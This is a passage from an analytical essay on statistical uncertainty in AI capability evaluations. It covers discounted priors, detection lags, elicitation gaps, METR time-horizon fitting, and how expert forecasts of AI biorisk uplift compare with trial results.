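α becomes δα + c, and β becomes δβ + 1.

Discounting old data also discounts the original prior. With δ = 0.8, the Gamma(1, 10) prior starts with the weight of ten years of observation and has the weight of about one year after a decade. A strong but wrong prior therefore distorts later estimates much less than it would without discounting.

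Down-weighting older years reduces the effective sample size, because the weighted exposure levels off at 1/(1 − δ) years, however long the record becomes. The table compares this loss with the gain in tracking a rate that doubles every year.

| Method | Weighted exposure | Estimate as a share of the latest year's rate, if the rate doubles yearly | 95% interval if the average is one event a year |
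|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, no discount | 10 years | 20% | 0.48 to 1.71 |
| δ = 0.8 | 5 years | 33% | 0.32 to 2.05 |
| δ = 0.5 | 2 years | 67% | 0.12 to 2.79 |

(Own calculations, ignoring the original prior and using the long-run values for the discounted methods.)

With δ = 0.5, the upper end of the interval is 23 times the lower end, and the estimate is still a third too low. No discount factor fixes both the wide interval and the low estimate. If the rate is constant, the discounted interval is also wider than it needs to be, because a weighted sum of counts varies less between data sets than a single Poisson count with the same mean.

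Dropping old data is a more extreme version of the same method. In the example with eight slow years and two fast ones, an analyst who uses Jeffreys' prior and only the last two years gets intervals that contain the current rate 96% of the time. But the intervals are wide, and a typical count of four events gives one from 0.7 to 4.8 a year. The analyst also has to know when the fast period began, and anyone who picks the date after looking at the counts will tend to find a change even if the rate was constant.

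Published trend estimates involve the same choice of time window. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that the horizon for offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The shorter window is probably the better guide to current progress, but it includes fewer models for estimating the trend.

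Analysts can also model growth, for instance by letting the arrival rate rise exponentially. This uses the whole record, but it assumes constant growth instead of a constant rate. AISI shortened its estimated doubling time within three months, and two models then exceeded the new trend as well, so the assumption of constant growth also needs a wide margin.

### The delay between crossing and detection

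Evaluators can count a crossing only after a test has detected it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a mathematical model of the delay. They place dangerous capabilities on one scale of severity and assume that a system whose true level is y_t fails every test above that level. Below it, tests detect the capability at a rate r(u) per unit of severity, which they call test sensitivity. The estimate ŷ is the highest level that any test has detected, and the probability that it is no higher than y is

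F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t.

This is the probability that every test between y and y_t misses. If the sensitivity is a constant r, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/r below the true level. The probability that evaluators still haven't noticed that the system crossed a threshold y* is exp(−r(y_t − y*)), which falls as the system moves further past the threshold.

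Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and a capability that rises by one unit per time step. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts the expected delay in detecting the crossing from 1.5 steps to 0.5. With the less sensitive tests, evaluators miss the crossing entirely in just under 10% of cases.

They then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if nobody had built harder tests. For the evaluators with weaker tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 40%, but their expected delay falls to 1.27 steps because the average includes only the crossings they detect. An institute that judged its tests by the delay in known cases could therefore think they had improved. When the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity falls, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

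Missed and late detections bias the estimated arrival rate downwards. If crossings occur once a year on average and evaluators independently miss 40% of them, the recorded events follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of 0.6 a year, and the estimate approaches 0.6 as the record grows. If every detection comes half a year late, a two-year record that starts when crossings begin will contain 1.5 events on average instead of two (own calculations). A constant delay matters less as the record grows, but a lengthening delay continues to lower the measured rate.

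In the 2024 model, budgets affect how sensitive the tests are. In one simulation, competition between developers reduces spending on new tests. Tests funded early keep estimates accurate until capability exceeds what they can measure, and then the error grows quickly. Bova and colleagues find that evaluators who test only near the current frontier accumulate bias, while those who test only around a distant threshold miss the trend towards it. They recommend dividing the budget between the frontier and the threshold.

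Zero Energy shows how such a lag can arise in practice. AISI needed five months to design and build the range, and a model solved it in the first test. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons more than double in five months (own calculation). The model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September, according to CursDeGuvernare, and AISI published the result on 1 December. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, which failed, so it could narrow down when models became able to solve the range. Retesting older models on each new range is an easy way to date capabilities that emerged before the range was ready.

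All the numerical results in the 2024 paper are theoretical. Bova and colleagues chose the sensitivities for illustration, assumed there were no false positives to keep the mathematics simple, and wrote that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered applying the model to real evaluations but found it hard to infer test sensitivity from published results.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) includes an extension that uses time-horizon data from the research organisation METR. It projects that time horizons will double every seven months until 2030, and estimates that a task which takes a human twice as long costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation covers every difficulty from the tasks that a model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. When money is short, the simulated evaluator drops the hardest tasks first.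 Halving the budget therefore removes roughly the last doubling of task length, and cutting it to a tenth removes about the last three (own calculation from the paper's cost formula).

Bova then compares two ways of detecting when models reach a horizon of about two weeks. The first, a weighted score of the tasks solved, resembles how developers usually set thresholds. With a reduced budget, it detects the crossing late, and often not by 2030. The second fits a logistic curve of success against task length and estimates the horizon from it. This method shows no such delay, even under large budget cuts, because it can extrapolate beyond the hardest task in the test.

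That advantage is partly built into the simulation, which generates successes from the same kind of logistic curve that the second method fits. The simulation also gives every model the same average slope, although the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. Real models may fail on long tasks for reasons that don't arise on short ones. The method also needs some failures to locate the curve, and Mythos Preview had no failures on the longest tasks in AISI's suite. The assumed trend is also already too slow. AISI calculates from METR's results that the doubling time has been about four months since late 2024. At that rate, if costs rise in proportion to task length, a full evaluation becomes about eight times as expensive every year, compared with about three times under Bova's assumption (own calculation).

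## Errors that more data do not repair

The effect of a wrong prior on a success probability or an arrival rate shrinks as data accumulate, because the data carry information about that quantity. Two other errors persist however much data an evaluator collects. The first is a wrong model of the data, in which the likelihood describes something other than the quantity of interest or misstates the noise. The second is a wrong prior on a quantity that the data cannot identify, meaning that different values of it would produce the same observations. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem assumes that neither error is present, so its guarantee does not cover them.

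### A fixed bias and a shrinking interval

Suppose that in the normal model every observation is too low by a fixed amount b on average. With a flat prior, the 95% interval is still the data average x̄ plus or minus zs/√n, but x̄ is now θ − b + sZ/√n. The interval contains the true rate θ only if Z lies within z of b√n/s, which gives

coverage = Φ(z − b√n/s) − Φ(−z − b√n/s) (own derivation).

Unless the bias b is zero, b√n/s grows without limit as n grows and coverage falls to zero, because the interval keeps narrowing but the bias does not shrink. The shift caused by a wrong prior, however, shrinks faster than the interval.

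The table compares a small bias with the badly wrong prior from the earlier example. That prior had the same weight as 10 observations, and its mean differed from the true value by one standard deviation of a single observation.

| Observations | Coverage with the wrong prior | Coverage with a fixed bias of 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 94% |
| 100 | 85% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 11% |
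| 10,000 | 95% | practically 0% |

(Own calculations in the normal model, for a nominal coverage of 95%.)

The prior ruins the interval when there are ten observations, but by a thousand it hardly matters, and the bias, which had little effect at ten, ruins the interval instead. Gustafson and Greenland's *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* describes the same problem in epidemiology. As the sample grows, researchers who ignore missing data or unmeasured differences between groups estimate the wrong quantity more precisely, and the probability that their intervals contain the right one tends to zero.

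A model can also centre its interval correctly but understate the noise in the data. As data accumulate, coverage then settles at a fixed level below the nominal one. For example, if an evaluator treats ten questions about each task as independent when any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval has coverage of about 60%, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not raise it (own calculation).

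### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and a large enough token budget to bring out a model's capabilities. Evaluators measure success with their own elicitation, but they often need to know what the model could do for someone who elicits it better.

Suppose a model would succeed 60% of the time with the best elicitation but only 30% of the time with weak elicitation. An evaluator with a flat prior computes the usual credible interval.

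| Attempts | Typical 95% interval | Coverage of the measured rate, 30% | Coverage of the true rate, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 61% | 92% | 62% |
| 30 | 17% to 48% | 93% | 8% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 95% | practically 0% |

(Own calculations, assuming independent attempts. The typical interval is the one for a success fraction of exactly 30%.)

The interval narrows around 30%, which is half the true rate. The problem can't be detected from the pass-or-fail record, because a model with a true rate of 30% and perfect elicitation would produce the same pattern of results. The ten-attempt interval contains the true rate fairly often only because it is so wide.

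The success rate under a token cap can also be zero even though the model succeeds with more tokens, as happened on AISI's range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had set its cap below that level and Claude Mythos Preview had failed a thousand times, the 95% upper bound under a flat prior would have been 0.3% (own calculation), and further failures would have lowered it.

### A prior on the elicitation gap

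An evaluator can include the gap between the measured and true success rates in the statistical model. Let m be the measured rate, θ the true rate, and g the share of the true rate that the test elicits, so that m = gθ and θ = m/g. The attempts identify m but not g. If the evaluator's prior on g is independent of m, the posterior on g equals the prior, apart from a small correction because θ cannot exceed 1.

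It is easiest to work with logarithms, because log θ = log m − log g and the two uncertainties add. If log g has a standard deviation of τ, the 95% interval for log θ extends about

1.96·√((1 − m)/(nm) + τ²)

to each side (own derivation). Attempts reduce only the first term, so the half-width never falls below 1.96τ.

Suppose the prior on g has a median of 0.65 and a τ of 0.2, which puts 95% of its probability between 0.44 and 0.96. With a measured rate of 30%, the interval for the true rate runs from 28% to 76% after 100 attempts, from 31% to 69% after 1,000, and from 31% to 68% with unlimited data. After about 58 attempts, elicitation already accounts for most of the uncertainty (own calculations). An evaluator who wants a narrower interval then needs a different kind of evidence, such as results from the same tasks repeated with better tools or a larger budget.

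This interval contains the true rate of 60%, but only because the prior allows for a g of 0.5. If elicitation were somewhat worse, with a g of 0.4 and a true rate of 75%, coverage would be about 52% after 100 attempts and 4% after 1,000 (own calculation). With unlimited data, the interval contains the true rate exactly when g lies in the prior's 95% range, so its coverage over many evaluations is the share of elicitation gaps that fall in that range.

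### When a wrong prior on an unidentified quantity does little harm

Gustafson and Greenland tested how much such priors matter in a study of silica dust and lung cancer. Of 4,626 industrial sand workers, 109 died of lung cancer, against an expected 68.1. Nobody had recorded which workers smoked, so the excess could partly reflect smoking.

Their model treats the number of deaths as a Poisson count with mean

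68.1 · R · (p₁ + p₂A + p₃B)/(q₁ + q₂A + q₃B).

R is the relative risk from silica, and A and B are the relative risks for current and former smokers compared with people who never smoked. The p's are the shares of never, current and former smokers among the workers, and the q's are the corresponding shares in the general population. A single death count is not enough to separate R from the other unknowns, so the analysis also needs priors. Gustafson and Greenland based these priors on a large smoking study, a sample of 199 workers and a national survey.

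The resulting 95% interval for R was 1.12 to 1.73. An analysis that ignored smoking gave 1.31 to 1.91.

Gustafson and Greenland then simulated data from eight generating distributions that differed from the prior. Each moved the average log risks for current and former smokers up or down by one prior standard deviation, and halved the precision of the prior on either the workers' or the population's smoking shares. Average coverage stayed between 92.0% and 95.2%, compared with 94.8% when the generating distribution matched the prior.

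The loss of coverage was mild for reasons specific to this study. The smokers' risks appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so their errors almost cancel. Raising the risk for current smokers by one prior standard deviation changes the estimate of R by only about 0.1%. The workers' smoking shares matter more, but they account for only about 23% of the variance of log R, and nearly all the rest comes from chance variation in the number of deaths. Doubling the variance from smoking shares lowers coverage to about 92%, close to the simulated values. With ten times as many deaths, the same error would lower it to 86%, and with unlimited data to 83% (own calculations).

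Gustafson and Greenland's example of a survey with missing answers shows a larger loss. The survey has 500 people, and typically a third do not respond. The data cannot identify the gap in the log odds of a "yes" between non-respondents and respondents. A gap of 2 means the odds are about seven times as high among non-respondents. The Bayesian analysis uses a uniform prior on gaps from −2 to 2. For comparison, they computed an interval designed to have at least 95% coverage at every gap in that range.

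| Source of the true gaps | Interval assuming no gap | Bayesian interval | Interval for every gap from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from −2 to 2 | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| Even from −1 to 1 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Even from −1 to 3 | 40% | 84% | 95% |
| Even from −3 to 3 | 30% | 80% | 93% |
| Always 2 | 9% | 71% | 95% |
| Average length | 11 points | 28 points | 33 points |

(Simulated average coverage of 95% intervals for the share of "yes" answers. Lengths are in percentage points.)

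The elicitation example is more like this survey than like the silica study, because the unidentified gap accounts for most of the final interval's width. An evaluator who assumes perfect elicitation is like the analyst who assumes no gap, and gets the narrowest and least reliable interval. An evaluator who can justify limits on the gap, but not a distribution within them, may prefer the third method, whose intervals were only 18% longer than the Bayesian ones.

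Some quantities fall between these cases. Gustafson and Greenland also simulated studies that misclassify some people's exposure to a risk, much as an automated grader mislabels some of a model's answers. The data limit the error rates a little, since a test cannot produce more false positives than positives. Intervals that ignored misclassification had 44% coverage. With overconfident priors on the classification's accuracy, coverage was 87% when the priors were centred too high and 95% when they were centred too low, so overrating a grader is the worse mistake in this example.

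Gustafson and Greenland recommend starting with a prior broad enough to include the range of serious opinion, then simulating coverage under generating distributions that differ from it. In this check on the elicitation prior, coverage with plentiful data falls from 95% to 67% if the logarithms of the true gaps are spread twice as widely as the evaluator assumed (own calculation).

### METR's penalty as a hidden prior

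Analysts can also use a prior without intending to. For a task that takes a human t hours, the curve from which METR reads off a model's time horizon gives a success probability of

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Until March 2026, METR's software chose h and β by maximising 10 times the log-likelihood minus β², as METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Subtracting this β² penalty from the log-likelihood has the same effect as multiplying the likelihood by a bell curve centred on zero. The penalty was therefore a prior on the slope β, and its most probable value was zero, at which a task's length has no effect on success. METR calls the penalty a mistake. Making it negligible cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

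The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, but the effect on the 50% horizon, h, depended on where the data lay. The strongest models succeed at most tasks in the suite, so the data fix the upper part of their curves and hardly constrain the point where success falls to 50%. A shallower curve reaches that point at a longer task length. Suppose the data fix a model's success at 80% for tasks of 70 minutes. With a slope of 0.60, h is 11.8 hours, and with a slope of 0.55 it is 14.5 hours (own calculation). For weak models, which fail most tasks, a shallower curve tends to lower h. Models in between have data on both sides of the 50% point, so the slope matters less.

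The data do inform the slope, so this prior would have little influence given enough tasks of every length. But the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Running the same tasks more often would not have made up for the lack of longer ones.

### The shape of the success curve

Removing the penalty still leaves the assumption that success follows this particular curve, and METR's check on Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that it doesn't. The curve treats failure on very short tasks as almost impossible, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails them, so the fitted curve becomes shallower. When METR replaced every result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimate fell even though performance improved, which is a sign that the likelihood is wrong, and observing more failures on short tasks would not correct that.

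METR tried other curves, including some that allow for failures on trivial tasks and some that assume no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Several of them predicted results on unseen task families about as well as the standard curve, and one that used the same slope for all models did best.

Other choices mattered as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the horizon too, because the tasks that appear longest are often ones with overestimated lengths. METR's rough correction lowers the horizon by 25% to 40% under its standard type of curve, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

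METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside its confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The intervals are wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the one for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's lowest combined estimate is 5 hours and 9 minutes, just below that range. It uses only private tasks, allows for failures on trivial ones, and corrects for errors in task length.

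The width of the intervals offers limited reassurance, because most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizon. METR computes its intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts. This accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for an error common to all of them. A larger suite of the same kind would narrow the intervals without correcting such an error. METR had already warned in January 2026 that most of its longer tasks had no measured human times. A systematic error in their estimated lengths could therefore distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025, whereas independent errors had little effect on the overall results.

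By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Data from longer tasks can locate the 50% point for strong models.

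### Four growth curves that fit equally well

The choice of curve matters even more when forecasters use the same tasks to estimate how soon models will reach much longer horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent Bayesian reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fitted four growth curves to METR's data. All four matched the existing results about equally well but gave different dates for future horizons.

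| Growth in the logarithm of the horizon | One-month tasks, 95% credible interval | 125-year tasks, 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential growth) | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

(Dates at which models reach a 50% success rate.)

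The fourth shape, in which ability levels off, almost never reaches either threshold. Each interval assumes its own shape is right, so none includes the uncertainty about the shape. The linear model's interval for 125-year tasks begins 18 months after the quadratic model's average date of December 2029. The linear model also gives a precise-looking doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, but the other three shapes have no constant doubling time.

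The reanalysis also included a model in which ability becomes infinite at some date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior. Comparing the two distributions is a simple test of whether the data inform a quantity at all. It is less useful when the data inform the quantity only partly, because the posterior can differ from the prior and still depend heavily on it.

The post's claim about 80% horizons is less secure. The post distinguishes a task of typical difficulty for its length from one picked at random from tasks of that length. Some tasks are far harder than their length suggests, and they lower the average success rate. This made the 80% horizon about ten times shorter for a randomly picked task than for a typical one, and the post concluded that METR's published figures were too high by roughly that factor.

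METR researchers replied that their method is closer to the version for randomly picked tasks, because it fits one curve to all tasks at once. The post's author accepted that it had been wrong to describe METR's figures as typical-task horizons. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the post's two versions gave about 110 and 5 minutes, and METR's figure was 42 minutes.

A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suggested that much of the disagreement came from how tasks were handled when their human times were guessed rather than measured. The reanalysis counted errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which would make the horizon for a random task too short. It also treated all human times as known, so its credible intervals are too narrow, as the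 post acknowledges.

### Recalibration with a missing variable

Analysts can sometimes correct a wrong model by checking its intervals against known outcomes and widening them. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this on simulated regressions with 20 coefficients. They fitted each model to 30 observations, recalibrated it on another 30 and tested it on 300. They used 90% prediction intervals, which should contain 90% of new observations.

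When the model was correct, the ordinary Bayesian intervals never reached 90% coverage, and their coverage fell to about 50% when the prior was far from the true coefficients. The recalibrated intervals, which were wide enough to contain 90% of the outcomes in the second data set, reached 90% coverage unless the prior was very badly placed.

Melev and Kauermann then left out a variable that affected the outcome. Recalibration still restored 90% coverage when the variable's coefficient was 1, but only partly closed the gap when it was 3. They attribute much of this shortfall to numerical limits. The fitted model gave the observed outcomes such tiny probabilities that the computer's random samples contained no values that extreme, so the procedure could not make the intervals wide enough. The result does not prove that recalibration must fail when a variable is missing.

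More data for the original model would not have solved the problem either. The simulation fixed the noise variance at 4, but a missing variable with a coefficient of 3 raises the real variance to 13. Even if all the other coefficients were known exactly, a nominal 90% interval would contain only 64% of new observations. If the missing variable's coefficient were 1, the interval would contain 86% (own calculations).

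Recalibration also requires known outcomes for the quantity of interest. Melev and Kauermann had these outcomes because they drew the recalibration and test data from the same process. An evaluator with weak elicitation has outcomes only for the measured rate. Intervals recalibrated on those outcomes would cover the measured rate correctly but still miss the rate the model could reach with better elicitation.

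## How accurate expert and developer priors have been

An analyst can judge a prior by comparing earlier forecasts from the same source with what happened. Two surveys on biological risk allow this comparison. In one, experts underestimated AI progress, expecting AI to master a difficult virology test years later than it did. In the other, experts greatly overestimated how much language models would help novices in a laboratory.

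### A virology test mastered years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Both groups estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how that risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

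In the survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected an AI system to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. The test poses problems that arise in laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare AI systems with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached this level by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability in the survey, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

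The wrong date also affects the risk estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI had already matched the team, so anyone who used the 0.3% figure because that seemed years away was using one-fifth of the experts' own estimate for that case.

The survey is weaker evidence of poor calibration than 68 independent forecasts would be, because the respondents all forecast the same event and unusually fast progress would have made them all wrong together. A median also doesn't show how wide a forecaster's distribution was. A forecaster whose median was five years away, and who assumed a constant chance per month, would have put the probability of a crossing within six months at about 7% (own calculation). The early result is therefore surprising, but a calibrated forecaster would see surprises of this size on about one question in 15.

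Other forecasts of test performance, including AISI's for cyber tasks, have erred in the same direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues also write in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that benchmark results have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

### A laboratory trial with fewer successes than forecast

Parry and colleagues mainly examine a set of forecasts that were too high. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work related to building a virus. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many participants would succeed.

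*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 participants with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet without language models. The other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was the share of participants who completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus.

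| Source | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median of 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median of 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median of 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption in the trial's power analysis | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The median forecast was about twice the actual result for the internet group and five times the actual result for the group with language models, so the larger error was in predicting how much AI would help.

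The superforecasters came closest, but the groups of forecasters were small, so this is weak evidence that a forecasting record helps more than knowledge of the field. The clearest difference, between the virologists' forecasts and everyone else's for the group with language models, had a p-value of 0.065. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the ordering of the three groups of forecasters held in just over 75% of the samples. Even the superforecasters' median forecast for the group with language models was three times the observed rate.

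Dropouts don't explain the low completion rate. Hong and colleagues counted people who left early as failures, but only 64 members of the language-model group met the attendance requirement, and 4 completions out of 64 is still only 6.3%. The team also loosened the success criterion for producing the virus before it knew who was in which group.

Some of the forecasts for individual tasks were too low. Hong and colleagues report that success at growing cells was much more common than expected, at 55% in the internet group and 69% in the language-model group. Experts had thought the task depended on skills that people normally learn from a mentor. The other two tasks in the sequence proved much harder than expected.

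The trial also doesn't rule out that the language models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the combined results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that the language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three-task sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, compared with 0.79 in the raw counts, because the Bayesian model also uses results from tasks on which the language-model group did better.

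The results apply to mid-2025 models and to novices who had four hours of training in using them. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

One model, o3, connects the two surveys. It had matched the virologists on the written test by April 2025, and participants could use it from the trial's first day in June. At about the same time, experts underestimated how well AI could do on a test and overestimated how much it would help novices. An evaluator who responded to the first error by raising every forecast would overestimate the help to novices even more.

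### The trial as a Bayesian update

The median forecast of 27% can serve as the mean of a prior on the completion rate in the language-model group. The survey's median does not specify a prior sample size, so the table includes three. Each prior is updated on the 4 completions and 73 failures.

| Prior with mean 27% | Prior sample size | Prior probability of 4 or fewer completions | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
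|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.08, 2.92) | 4 | 15% | Beta(5.08, 75.92) | 6.3% | 2.1% to 12.4% |
| Beta(5.4, 14.6) | 20 | 0.8% | Beta(9.4, 87.6) | 9.7% | 4.7% to 16.3% |
| Beta(27, 73) | 100 | 0.007% | Beta(31, 146) | 17.5% | 12.3% to 23.4% |

(Own calculations, assuming that participants succeed independently with one constant probability.)

The weakest prior has almost no effect on the interval, which runs from 2.1% to 12.6% under a flat prior. Under the strongest prior, the lower end of the interval is more than twice the observed rate of 5.2%. The interval first excludes the observed rate at a prior sample size of about 24, less than a third of the number of participants (own calculations).

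If the true rate is close to 5.2%, it is 1.1 prior standard deviations from the weakest prior's mean, 2.3 from the middle prior's and 4.9 from the strongest prior's. Under the repair rule, restoring the strongest prior's coverage to 94% would take about 110,000 participants (own calculations).

The choice of expert matters most when the prior has moderate weight. With a prior sample size of 20, the superforecasters' median of 16% gives an interval from 3% to 13%. The virologists' median of 40% gives an interval from 7% to 20%, which excludes the observed rate. With a prior sample size of 100, the superforecasters' interval also excludes the observed rate, because the interval starts at 7.1% (own calculations).

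A prior that is too high may lead a developer or regulator to restrict a model that adds little risk. The error in the virology survey was more dangerous, because its respondents would have expected several more years to prepare.

The trial team's prior also affected how much data it collected. The team expected completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, so it calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates were 6.6% and twice that, the same chance would require about 350 people per group (own calculation). Evaluators who overestimate success rates can therefore collect too little data to correct their estimates.

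After the results, Parry and colleagues questioned the forecasters again, and 65 of the original 77 took part. Their median forecast for the language-model group in a 2026 repeat of the trial was 7%. If 7% were the posterior mean from a prior with mean 27%, the prior sample size would be about 7 (own calculation). The forecasters probably gave their earlier view even less weight than this implies, because most also expected newer models to do better.

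The forecasters changed their estimates of real-world risk less. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable if they thought an outbreak depends on much besides novices' laboratory skills. When asked to imagine a later trial with success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, they gave a median risk of 0.7%.

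### Disagreement between experts and each expert's uncertainty

Analysts can base the width of a prior on the spread of best guesses across experts or on the uncertainty each expert states about their own guess. Either can be large while the other is small, as when experts give similar best guesses but each is very unsure.

In the follow-up survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a 2026 repeat ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, that range is about one participant wide. Even with a known true rate of 7%, chance alone would give the observed share a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points (own calculation). The forecasters had seen the same trial result and each other's forecasts, so the narrow range measures their agreement, and using it as the width of a prior would be a mistake.

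An analyst can convert either quantity into a prior sample size. A Beta prior with mean m and sample size n0 has variance v = m(1 − m)/(n0 + 1), so

n0 = m(1 − m)/v − 1.

Suppose nine experts' best guesses average 27%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between them. Each expert also states a standard deviation of 5 points around their own guess. The prior sample size depends heavily on which standard deviation the analyst uses.

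| Standard deviation used for the prior | Size | Prior sample size |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's stated uncertainty | 5 points | 78 |
| Spread between experts | 10 points | 19 |
| Both combined | 11.2 points | 15 |
| Standard error of the nine experts' average | 3.3 points | 176 |

(Own calculations.)

The combined figure comes from adding the two variances and describes a prior made by picking an expert at random, then drawing from that expert's distribution. The standard error treats the experts as nine independent measurements of the truth, which is hard to justify for people who read the same papers. In the trial, all three groups' medians were too high, and averaging more forecasters from those groups would not have removed the shared error. The combined figure also leaves out shared error, so even 15 may be too high.

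The research organisation SaferAI builds risk models that keep both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the steps of a ransomware attack. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed the results and estimated again. To preserve both kinds of uncertainty, the simulation draws all its values from one randomly chosen expert at a time.

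Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts stated more uncertainty when they were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts made little allowance for their colleagues being right. This correlation does not measure calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

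### How experts' intervals have scored in other fields

Measuring calibration requires questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Cooke's Classical Model, a method that risk analysts use in fields from volcanic hazards to food-borne disease, is built on such questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, describes how it works:

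1. For each test question, called a seed variable, the expert states three values: one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
2. The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The analyst counts how often the truth fell in each range and computes 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ), where N is the number of questions, sₖ is the observed share in range k and pₖ is the expected share.
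4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least that large, assuming independent questions.

On 20 questions, an expert's 90% intervals should miss twice. An expert with one miss on each side and the other answers split evenly around the median scores 1. Two misses on each side give a score of 0.62, and five on each side give 0.00014. An expert whose intervals are too wide to ever miss still scores 0.24 (own calculations), so with this many questions the test penalizes overconfidence much more than excessive caution.

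The method weights each expert by the product of their calibration score and a second score that rewards narrow distributions. It can give experts with low calibration scores no weight, however narrow their distributions are.

In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015 and found that less than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. That fraction is a pass rate for experts, so it doesn't measure the share of intervals that missed the true value. Combining the experts' judgments with weights based on performance was generally more accurate and more informative than weighting everyone equally.

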